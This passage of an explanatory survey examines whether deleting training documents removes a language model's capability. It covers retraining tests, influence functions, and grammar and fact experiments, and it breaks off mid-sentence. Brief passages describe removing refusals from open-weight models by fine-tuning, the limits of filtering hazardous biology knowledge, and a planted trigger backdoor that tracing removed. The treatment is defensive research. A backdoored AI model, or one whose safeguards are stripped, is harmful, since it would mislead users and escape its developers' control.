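# Does deleting the supporting training documents remove a capability from an AI model, or does the model rebuild it?

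## What it means to delete the documents behind a capability

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. Almost everything the model can do comes from that collection, from matching a verb to its subject to answering questions about virology. Developers sometimes delete the documents that seem to give a model an unwanted capability, train on the rest, and expect the capability to be gone. Researchers make the same kind of deletion to find out where a capability came from. Sometimes the capability does disappear. In other cases the model still has it, which raises the question of how the model acquired it.

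Suppose a developer wants a chemistry model that can help students but cannot explain one industrial process. The developer searches the training data for documents that describe the process and deletes the ones it finds, but keeps the textbooks, the safety sheets for the ingredients and the equipment catalogues. The finished model may be unable to give a useful account of the process. It may also produce a passable account by combining the general chemistry it learned from the remaining documents. Or it may produce the same account because the search missed one trade-magazine article. The last two cases require different remedies, but someone who sees only the model's answers cannot tell them apart.

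### Training and deletion

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and takes the most computing power. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the pretraining corpus, the large body of text the developer has gathered. As it does this, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The finished weights do not hold the documents as separate items, so nobody can simply take one out of the model.

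Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Companies use it to adapt a general model for work such as legal drafting or medical notes. It can also restore a capability that deleting training documents had removed.

Data filtering removes selected documents or tokens from the corpus before training. Developers usually choose what to remove with keyword lists and classifiers (small models that label text to keep or discard). They have used these tools in particular to remove text about hazardous biology and chemistry.

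An unlearning algorithm takes a model already trained on the data and changes its weights so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. This takes far less compute than retraining from scratch, but it guarantees less, because a model can behave as if it lacks some knowledge and still have it.

### Facts, grammar, skills and specialist knowledge

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "capability" broadly, as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. Research on deletion covers four kinds of capability, and there are reasons to expect deletion to affect them differently.

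A fact is a single relation, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A handful of sentences may state it outright, while thousands of others (about the Polish parliament, or embassies in Warsaw) give indirect evidence for it. A grammatical regularity is a pattern that holds across sentences whatever their topic. For example, English speakers accept "the boy hurt himself" and reject "the boy hurt herself". A skill, such as adding two numbers or translating a paragraph, is a procedure that works on new inputs. A model may be able to build one skill out of others. Specialist knowledge, such as a virologist's, is a large set of linked facts and methods, much of it found in a fairly small technical literature.

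Early evidence suggests that deletion weakens some capabilities much more than others. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, deleted examples of four English constructions from a corpus and, separately, sentences that supported particular facts. In their larger training runs, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four constructions. Accuracy on the facts fell by less than four percentage points. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that filtering works for specialist knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. They do not expect the same for a general tendency such as writing toxic text, which requires no precise knowledge. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain a pattern across several studies.

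### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence is training text that contains the fact, construction or skill a researcher is testing. Indirect evidence is training text that doesn't contain the target but still helps the model learn it. The distinction comes from research on how children learn language.

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between direct and indirect evidence with an invented word, "wug". The learner has to tell that "wug loves himself" is right and "wug loves herself" is wrong. Seeing the sentence "wug loves himself" is direct evidence. "Wug is helping himself" is indirect evidence, since it has the same structure but a different verb. "Wug helped his friend" is more indirect because it has no reflexive pronoun and only "his" shows the gender.

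Studies differ on what counts as direct or indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues, who delete a whole construction at a time, count any sentence with a reflexive like "himself" as direct evidence, including the sentence about helping that Oba and colleagues count as indirect. A claim that a model learned something "from indirect evidence alone" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the filter removed. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), a study of how neural networks learn syntax, acknowledges that sentences it classes as indirect may carry important cues.

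### The retraining test

The most straightforward way to find out whether a set of documents matters is the retraining test, which compares what a model trained with the documents can do with what a model trained without them can do. Sindlinger and colleagues follow its basic form. They train one model on the full corpus and another on only the text that lacks a given property, starting both from the same random weights. They then check whether each model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one that differs only in that property. If only the model trained on the full corpus does, the deleted text was responsible for that ability.

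The logic holds only if nothing else differs between the two models, and a deletion always changes something else. It shrinks the corpus, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, which kept the total at 550 billion tokens for every model. A deletion can also make the remaining text easier or harder to learn from. In *A Unified Assessment*, some models became better at forming questions after the direct evidence was removed, perhaps because the deleted sentences were complicated and the remaining text was easier to learn from. Models can also differ by chance from one training run to the next. Sindlinger and colleagues had the resources for only one run per condition, whereas Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, repeated each deletion from five different starting points.

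Such tests are rare mainly because they are expensive. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the nonprofit group behind much of the *Deep Ignorance* work, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and nonprofit groups cannot afford them, and that the companies that can are secretive about their pretraining. The main cheaper substitutes are influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example had less weight.

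### The retained fraction

A retraining test yields two scores, and it is tempting to divide one by the other. Take an invented multiple-choice test with four options per question, so that guessing earns 25%. The model that trained on everything scores 65%. The model that trained without the key documents scores 35%. Dividing 35 by 65 suggests that more than half of the capability survived, but most of that 35% is what a model would get by guessing. The retained fraction takes the guessing out of both scores:

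retained fraction = (score after deletion − chance) ÷ (score without deletion − chance)

Here that is (35 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25), or 10 ÷ 40. One quarter of the capability remains.

To see why the subtraction is right, suppose a model knows the answers to some share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score is then *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). Solving for *k* gives about 53% for the first model and 13% for the second, or about a quarter as much. This kind of rescaling is common. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a public ranking of models that sets chance to zero on every test before averaging, because otherwise a hard test with few options looks easier than it is. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that filtering cut accuracy on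 a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline, which corresponds to a retained fraction of about two thirds.

Of the scores used to calculate this number, the chance score is the least trustworthy. One divided by the number of options is often too low. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets chance at the accuracy of the best constant answer, so a model that always gives the same answer gets no credit. Even this baseline can miss other shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. On the invented numbers above, a model that used this shortcut but knew no biology would seem to retain slightly more than half of the capability (21 ÷ 40). O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other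 models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

The formula also gives misleading results when the full model never learned the material. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, with their smallest training corpus, accuracy on one type of question construction was 21.8%, where chance is 50%, and fell to 12.6% after deletion. The formula gives a retained fraction of 133%, even though the score fell. It is hardly more reliable when the full model scores just above chance. If chance is 25% and deletion lowers the score from 30% to 27%, the retained fraction is 40%, but one point of noise in the second score moves it to 20% or 60%.

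Benchmarks also have a ceiling. If a test is so easy that both models score in the high nineties, the retained fraction will be close to one regardless of how the deletion affected the harder parts of the subject. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect because they keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through clear instructions, worked examples or some fine-tuning. Without enough of it, a model may fail a test it could pass. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of what models infer from scattered training data, notes that models without the relevant fine-tuning often refuse its questions, which makes their baseline scores too low. If the model after deletion is the one that refuses, the retained fraction comes out too low and the deletion looks more effective than it was. O'Brien and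 colleagues acknowledge that their attempts to extract knowledge set only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get.

### Four reasons a capability may be present after deletion

If the scores are sound and the retained fraction is well above zero, the simplest explanation is leakage, meaning that the deletion missed some of the direct evidence. Leakage is common. Facts appear under nicknames and alternative spellings, grammatical filters depend on software that misreads some sentences, and, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out, unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect leakage in the one construction that survived their filter. One check is to filter more strictly and train again. If the capability shrinks, leakage is a plausible cause, but a stricter filter also removes related text,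 so the result is not conclusive on its own. Invented words allow a cleaner test. Oba and colleagues inserted theirs into a Wikipedia corpus between 0 and 100 times, and because the words occurred nowhere else, a model could not have learned them from missed copies.

A model may also infer the missing material from related text. In *Connecting the Dots*, researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris, though no training document identified it. This is called out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws a conclusion that its training documents never state, without having those documents in the prompt. Researchers can test for inference by deleting the related text as well and comparing the result with deleting an equal amount of unrelated text. Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison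 for 15 grammatical phenomena, but left the direct evidence in the corpus. Removing the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 points more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This shows that related text contributes to learning, but showing that it is enough by itself would require removing the direct evidence from both models' training data.

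A model may also assemble a skill from simpler ones. For example, a model that has seen plenty of French-to-English translation and plenty of English summaries may be able to summarise a French article in English, even if it has never seen an example. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that when a model gets a property by combining other things it has learned, no set of documents fully isolates that property. To test for assembly, researchers can keep examples of the combined skill out of every model's training data and withhold the components one at a time. If the French summaries fail whenever either translation or summarising is missing, and work when both are present, the model is assembling them. The border between assembly and inference is not sharp, and for grammar it may not exist.

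Finally, someone may supply the missing material later, by fine-tuning the model on it, pasting it into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. To measure the effect, researchers compare the same model before and after. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract and came close to the unfiltered model with it. Fine-tuning experiments also need a control in which the model is fine-tuned on unrelated text. If a capability returns after training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, the model already had it and the earlier test failed to bring it out.

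Only inference and assembly count as recomposition, the rebuilding of a capability from indirect evidence or simpler skills. A developer can fix leakage with a better filter, but preventing recomposition requires deleting a wider range of documents, and the model may lose general chemistry along with the process. No filter on the training data can stop a user from supplying a document after training.

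### Why open-weight models make the question urgent

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor what users ask, block some requests and correct the model when a problem appears. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives up most of these defences. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the weights after release, that users can remove safeguards, and that monitoring is harder when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

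Deletion appeals to open-weight developers because its effect remains in the weights that users download. Fine-tuning can remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous questions, but EleutherAI argues in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that a model that never learned the answers is unlikely to help even if it no longer refuses. OpenAI has adopted the idea to some extent. It filtered the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to documentation quoted by Fortune.

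The same conditions make a failed deletion hard to fix. If a developer discovers leakage or recomposition after release, it can release a corrected model, but the copies already in circulation stay the same. People who have those copies can also fine-tune them on any data they choose. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it will withstand fine-tuning by people who have little of that data.

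## How a capability is traced to training documents

A developer who wants to delete the documents behind a capability first has to find them. A keyword search finds documents that mention the topic, but the model may also have learned from documents that don't. Tracing methods start from an output, such as the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and rank the training documents by how much each one contributed to the model's ability to produce it. Most of these methods are faster ways to estimate the effect of removing a single document and retraining the model.

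### Leave-one-out influence

Training lowers the loss, a number that is small when the model gives a text a high probability and large when it doesn't. To measure the influence of one document, a researcher trains a model on the whole corpus and records its loss on the query. The researcher then deletes the document, trains again from the beginning and compares:

leave-one-out influence = loss on the query without the document − loss on the query with it

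A positive result means the document helped. Testing every document in a corpus of a million takes a million extra training runs, and even that is too few, because chance differences between runs can hide the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a tracing method that needs less computation, includes a check against true leave-one-out influence for just 50 training examples. The check took 2,550 training runs because, for each of 50 random seeds, one model was trained on all the data and 50 others were each trained with one example left out.

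### The influence-function formula

Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, replace the deletion with a tiny change in how much one document counts during training. Calculus then gives the effect on the finished model without any retraining. For a training document *z* and a query *q*, the score is

influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss. The training-example gradient, ∇L(*z*), is a list with one entry per model weight, giving the rate at which the loss on *z* would rise if that weight increased slightly. The query gradient, ∇L(*q*), is the same list for the query. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means multiplying the two lists on either side entry by entry and adding the products.

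The inverse Hessian accounts for some weights moving more easily than others. If the training loss curves steeply around a weight, the rest of the corpus holds that weight in place and removing one document hardly shifts it, but if the loss is nearly flat, removing the document can shift the weight a long way.

In the derivation set out by Sindlinger and colleagues, the document counts for an extra amount ε in training, and setting ε = −1/*n* deletes it from a corpus of *n* documents. At the minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the documents cancel out. They must still cancel after a small change in ε, so the weights move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(*z*). Multiplying this rate by −1/*n* gives the shift in the weights caused by deletion, and multiplying that shift by the query gradient gives the change in the query's loss. The published score leaves out the constant 1/*n*, which doesn't affect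 the ranking.

The estimate can be close to the true change in a very small model. Suppose the model is one number fitted to 100 measurements by minimizing half the squared error, so the best fit is their average. The average is 10, and one measurement is 30. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for that measurement is 10 − 30 = −20, so the formula predicts that deleting it will change the fit by −20/100, or −0.2. The average of the other 99 measurements is about 9.798, so the actual change is about −0.202.

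### Approximating the Hessian

A language model has far too many weights for an exact calculation. The smaller of the two models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained has about 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. They compressed every gradient, scaled all the gradients to the same length, and then compared three methods that avoid the exact calculation.

Plain gradient similarity (GradSim) ignores curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats all weights as equally easy to move. A document scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's. TrackStar estimates curvature from the compressed gradients by recording which entries tend to be large together across the training documents and queries. It then gives less weight to directions that most queries share. K-FAC stays closest to the theory. It treats each layer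 separately and estimates that layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. This requires assuming that the signals and gradients are statistically independent. EK-FAC refines K-FAC to correct some of the resulting error.

### Why the theory fits neural networks poorly

The derivation assumes that the model has reached the lowest point of its loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model well before that. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian of a modern network is either singular, so it has no inverse, or indefinite, meaning the loss curves downward in some directions. In either case, the formula is strictly undefined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original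 version performs poorly in practice.

The usual fix is to substitute a related matrix with no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, the resulting score approximates how a trained model changes when the loss on one document is pushed up or down while a penalty keeps the weights and outputs close to where they were. A model retrained without the document starts from scratch and may develop the same capability in another way, which is the possibility that matters for deletion.

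Better approximations would not remove all of the disagreement between methods. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed the effects accurately for a simple classifier of clothing pictures. The rankings of training examples differed depending on whether an example was removed or given more weight, and on whether the effect was measured by the loss on the query or the raw score of the answer. A developer who plans to delete documents needs to rank them by how their deletion would affect the behaviour in question. The standard formula ranks them by the effect of small changes in weight, usually using the loss as a proxy for the behaviour.

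### Redundancy

Suppose a fact appears in 100 documents and a model needs any 10 of them to learn it. Deleting any one document leaves 99, and the model still learns the fact, so each document has a leave-one-out influence of zero, although together they are the only source of the fact. Deleting the 50 highest-ranked documents also changes nothing. The model fails to learn the fact only when at least 91 documents are deleted, and no score for a single document reveals that threshold.

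Adding up the individual scores doesn't help, because the sum of a hundred zeros is still zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the effect in a small set of clustered points. Removing any one point that had a neighbour in its cluster didn't move the classifier's decision boundary, and only the one isolated point had a non-zero value. The Shapley value instead averages a document's contribution over all possible subsets of the corpus. In the example above, it would give each document one hundredth of the credit. This divides the credit more fairly, but the developer still can't tell from it that 90 deletions are too few.

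Real models have no such sharp threshold, and influence functions rarely return an exact zero. But influence functions have the same weakness with groups, because the standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) tests choosing which examples to keep rather than which to delete. The researchers picked between 500 and 5,000 pictures of handwritten digits or clothing by their individual scores and trained a new classifier on each selection. These classifiers did worse than ones trained on random selections. The researchers attribute poor results of this kind to selections that leave out whole classes of picture.

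Redundancy also makes the documents harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. They then varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. In one task, where each fact was the output of a made-up function, the share of the right documents that the TRAK method recovered fell from about 90% to under 10% as that number rose. The share recovered by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the query reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

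Part of the reason is the loss function. The standard loss multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. A word predicted with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its signal, even if it states the fact, and averaging over the whole document weakens that signal further. Yu and colleagues removed the multiplier and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. On average this raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The resulting list of 100 documents is much better, but it doesn't show how many of them to delete.

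### Isolating, retraining and tracing

In most evaluations of tracing on pretraining data, researchers assume that the top-ranked documents mattered. To test this assumption, Sindlinger and colleagues added a step to their retraining test. They checked whether tracing the full model led back to the sentences they had deleted.

For grammar, they used four samples of openly licensed text, ranging from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained 125-million-parameter models on the three smaller samples and a 356-million-parameter model on the largest. Besides reflexives such as "himself", they deleted sentences with negative polarity items, words like "anymore" that normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore"). They also deleted sentences that combine "there is" or "there are" with a quantifier ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"), and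 questions in which "which" has to stay next to its noun ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"). The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs on which each model preferred the correct version, with the full corpus and after deletion, where chance is 50%.

| Construction | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
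| Negative polarity items | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| "There" with a quantifier | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| "Which" questions | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

With the largest corpus, the retained fraction is about zero for reflexives, 11% for polarity items and 86% for the "there" sentences. The "which" questions are less informative because even the full model scored below chance in every column but the last, where it was only a little above chance.

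The result for polarity items depends on the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of the words, which favours shorter sentences. Averaging over length instead gives 99% for the full model and 91% for the filtered one, a retained fraction of 84%. They regard this result as spurious, because the word that makes a sentence correct also makes it longer, which raises its average. Both scores have a length bias, so I would put more weight on the reflexives, where the filtered model is at chance under either score.

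The "there" sentences are the exception. In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught 78% of the sentences it should have removed. The full model scored 91.7% after only 68 million tokens, so this pattern is evidently easy to learn, and the sentences the filter missed may have been enough to teach it, like the last 10 documents in the example above. However, missed sentences can't fully explain the difference between constructions, because the filter for "which" questions caught only 62% and accuracy on those still fell.

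### Why more of the facts survived

The factual experiment used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities. For each relation, the model ranks a list of possible answers (about 32 on average) and gets credit only if it puts the right one first under three different wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues limited the comparison to facts whose two entities appear together in at least 10 sentences, which left 601 facts in the openly licensed text and 3,221 in a separate Wikipedia corpus. For each of these facts that the full model knew, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentions both entities. They also deleted sentences that mention only one of them, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 or more sentences.

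Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on the openly licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia, drops of 3.7 and 3.2 points. These net figures hide a good deal of movement:

| Corpus | Facts the full model knew | Lost after deletion | Kept | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text, 5.6B tokens | 113 | 52 | 61 | 30 |
| Wikipedia, 4.8B tokens | 659 | 261 | 398 | 158 |

In one corpus 54% of the known facts survived, and in the other 60%. The retained fractions calculated from overall accuracy are higher, at 80% and 84%, because they also count facts that only the filtered model got right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the model gained these facts because deletion removed competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, it can more easily answer "Prague" when asked about the Czech Republic. Each model was trained only once, so some of the gains and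 losses may also be noise. With 1.3 billion tokens of the openly licensed text, the filtered model kept only 33 of 73 known facts.

Even so, deletion affected reflexives more than facts, and the filters explain much of the difference. The reflexive filter searched for the words themselves, so a model trained on the remaining text had almost never seen "himself" and had little basis for choosing it over "herself". A fact filter can't remove as much, because deleting every sentence about France would change the whole corpus, so "France" and often "Paris" remain in other contexts. The full model had barely learned the reflexive distinction at the two smaller training budgets, so there was little for deletion to remove until 1.3 billion tokens.

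Those contexts can be enough for a multiple-choice test. A model may prefer an answer because it is common or because it appears in related facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models correctly recalled facts whose entities never appeared together in a matched sentence. Leakage may also explain some of the surviving facts. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, so the surviving facts can't all be counted as recomposition.

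### What the traced documents contained

Sindlinger and colleagues used only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They searched five million sentences for those that favoured the correct answer over the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top 10 had the deleted property. K-FAC was the best model-based method for all four constructions. Its precision was 86% for the "there" sentences, about 50% for polarity items and "which" questions, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, the best precision was 35% on the openly licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula that doesn't use the model, scored 100% on reflexives because the contrast depends on one word.

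Many of the other sentences were indirect evidence, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for reflexives, the kind of sentence Dai and colleagues used influence functions to look for. For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top 10 sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth of the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length inflates the scores of short texts, not because the model learned from them.

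High precision is therefore a poor predictor of how much a deletion will lower the score. Tracing found the "there" sentences most reliably, yet deleting them lowered the score by only 6.8 points at the largest budget. It found reflexives least reliably, but deleting those lowered the score by 25.1 points.

### Procedural documents behind reasoning

An older study suggests that for some skills there may be no small set of documents to delete. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced answers from two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to pretraining documents. Ranking the full pretraining corpus for one query would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they used EK-FAC on a sample of five million documents. For each model they chose 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical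 ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

They then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened), and the sample may not have contained a document stating the answer. A further search found some mathematical answers and intermediate steps elsewhere in the sample, but in documents that had not ranked highly for influence.

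Material showing how to do the calculation ranked highly. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions did not share helpful documents in this way. Individual documents usually mattered less for mathematics questions than for factual ones.

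If that is right, deleting pages that contain the answer to a particular sum will have very little effect, and removing the skill would require deleting a lot of ordinary mathematics and code. Ruis and colleagues did not test this by retraining on a filtered pretraining corpus. They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed the documents that matter most because those documents are so rare. They think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view.

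### Deleting the documents that tracing finds

Some evidence on removing traced documents comes from smaller training sets. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, removed the 300 most influential documents and fine-tuned it again. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23.05, against 22.15 after removing 300 random documents. Removing the traced documents hurt prediction more than removing random ones, but the difference in perplexity was only about 4%.

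Yu and colleagues deleted top-ranked documents from an established fact-tracing benchmark and retrained the model. At their largest deletion, accuracy dropped by 8% when the usual version of TRAK ranked the documents, and by 40% when the version with the corrected loss ranked them. For EK-FAC, the drop increased from 30% to 46% with both of their changes. So a small drop after deletion may mean either that the capability is robust or that the ranking missed the documents that support it.

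The clearest success in tracing involved a planted behaviour. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, some of them altered so that a trigger in a certain context led to a wrong answer. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. They ranked the training examples by their effect on the answer itself, using TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. Removing the top 10% and retraining cut the trigger's success rate to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. Ranking by the loss on the whole response found the altered examples much less accurately.

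This case was favourable because nothing else in the data taught the false association and only about a tenth of the examples contained it, so deleting a tenth of the data could remove most of them. Common facts and general skills have neither advantage. In the example with 100 documents, deleting a list of 50 would achieve nothing even if every entry were correct.

A list of traced documents is good evidence about where to look and what kind of text the model drew on. It doesn't give the number of documents to delete, and it can't show what the model would learn from the rest. To find out, a developer has to delete progressively larger groups, retrain the model each time, and compare the results with those from random deletions of the same size.

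## Grammar learned after its direct examples are deleted

Grammar gives the cleanest tests of deletion, partly because a search rule can describe the form of a construction, whereas no such rule would find every passage that helps to explain an industrial process. A researcher can find nearly every phrase like "a beautiful five days" by searching for "a" or "an" followed by an adjective, a number and a plural noun. For patterns that don't depend on particular words, the researcher can search with a parser (software that labels the grammatical role of each word).

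Knowledge of grammar is also easy to measure. Researchers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the boy hurt himself" and "the boy hurt herself". The two share almost all their words, so topic and plausibility have little effect on the comparison. The model doesn't have to follow instructions, which removes most of the problem of weak elicitation. The standard collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, all generated from templates.

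### "A beautiful five days"

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and a number normally comes before an adjective. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied this pattern in BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words. That is closer in size to what a person might hear while growing up than to a commercial training set. They found the pattern in 2,448 sentences, about 0.02% of the total. They deleted those sentences, repeated some of the other text to keep the number of tokens the same, and trained new models.

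The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. To pass, a model had to score each phrase above four corrupted versions, one with the adjective and number swapped and three with a word missing. The scores corrected for how common the individual words were. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained without any examples of the pattern.

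Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin flips, which gives a retained fraction of 64%. But the four comparisons all involve the same correct phrase, so they aren't independent. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, which lowers the retained fraction to 54%. Either way, more than half of the ability survived. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0%, so short word sequences don't explain the result.

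Examples missed by the search don't explain the result well either. In a hand-checked sample, the search rule caught 17 of 18 examples. To see what a few missed examples could teach, the researchers turned 300 of the original phrases into a scrambled pattern, such as "five beautiful a days". This barely changed the models' scores on that pattern. Even when all the phrases were scrambled, models passed only 37% of the tests on the scrambled pattern, while models that had never seen the real pattern passed 47% of the tests on it.

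The next experiments also deleted related constructions. Deleting two kinds made the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average: phrases like "a few days", where "a" already goes with a plural, and sentences like "six months is a long time", which treat a quantity as a single thing. Evening out how often adjectives and numbers follow "a" also had a large effect. Deleting phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect, although they look most like the target. A random deletion as large as the biggest of these did much less damage than the ones that mattered. These figures describe the average score of the correct phrases, not the pass rate, so they don't show what fraction of the ability the model retained.

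This is good evidence of recomposition, because the ability survived the deletion of its direct examples but weakened when the related text was deleted too. Deleting the related text had much less effect on models that had also seen the construction itself. Models that saw about 1,200 examples with many different adjectives and nouns also generalised better than models that saw the same number with less variety. If deletion misses a few varied examples, a model could therefore learn more from them than their number suggests.

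### Fifteen filters and 160 models

A result for one odd construction might not hold for others. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, wrote 15 filters for grammatical patterns that the BLiMP benchmark tests and applied each one to a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens. One filter deletes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "a sketch of lights", but leaves these phrases in objects. A model could still learn from objects that "sketch" is the main noun, and from simpler sentences that verbs agree with the main noun. Combining the two would be enough to infer that "a sketch of lights doesn't appear" is right and "don't appear" is wrong.

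They trained two kinds of network with about 67 million weights each: transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each kind on the full corpus and the 15 filtered ones, using five random seeds, for a total of 160 models. On the tests that each filter targeted, accuracy fell by an average of 4.62 points for transformers, to 68.8%, and by 5.41 points for LSTMs, to 66.7%. Based on these averages, the retained fractions are about 80% for transformers and 76% for LSTMs.

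Scores fell far more on a few patterns. On the "sketch of lights" pairs, LSTMs lost 23.2 points and transformers lost 7.9. On pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", transformers lost 29.3 points and LSTMs lost 6.9, so neither design was consistently less affected by deletion.

Accuracy also understates the damage, because a model can become less certain without changing its answer. Both designs always gave "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" a higher probability than the version with "herself", before and after filtering, but the average gap between the two log-probabilities shrank from 8.3 to less than 5.

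The filters were designed to remove too much, which makes leakage a less likely explanation. But they were also narrow. The passive filter, for instance, deleted passives only of the verbs that appear in the test, so the models still saw passives of other verbs. Extending a familiar pattern to one more familiar word is a modest generalisation. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every reflexive instead of reflexives in particular positions, their largest model's performance fell to chance. The two results are compatible if a capability's survival depends on how many related sentences the filter leaves in the training data.

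### Which remaining sentences help

Patil and colleagues showed that the remaining text contained useful evidence, but they did not show which sentences supplied it. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues reused Patil's corpus, filters and transformer design to identify those sentences. They first trained five models on the full corpus, identical except for their starting weights. For each of the 15 phenomena, they set aside some minimal pairs for the search and kept the rest for the final test.

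They then needed something for the influence formula to measure. Accuracy won't do, because it jumps from wrong to right and has no useful gradient. They used the margin, *m*, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and turned it into a smooth loss:
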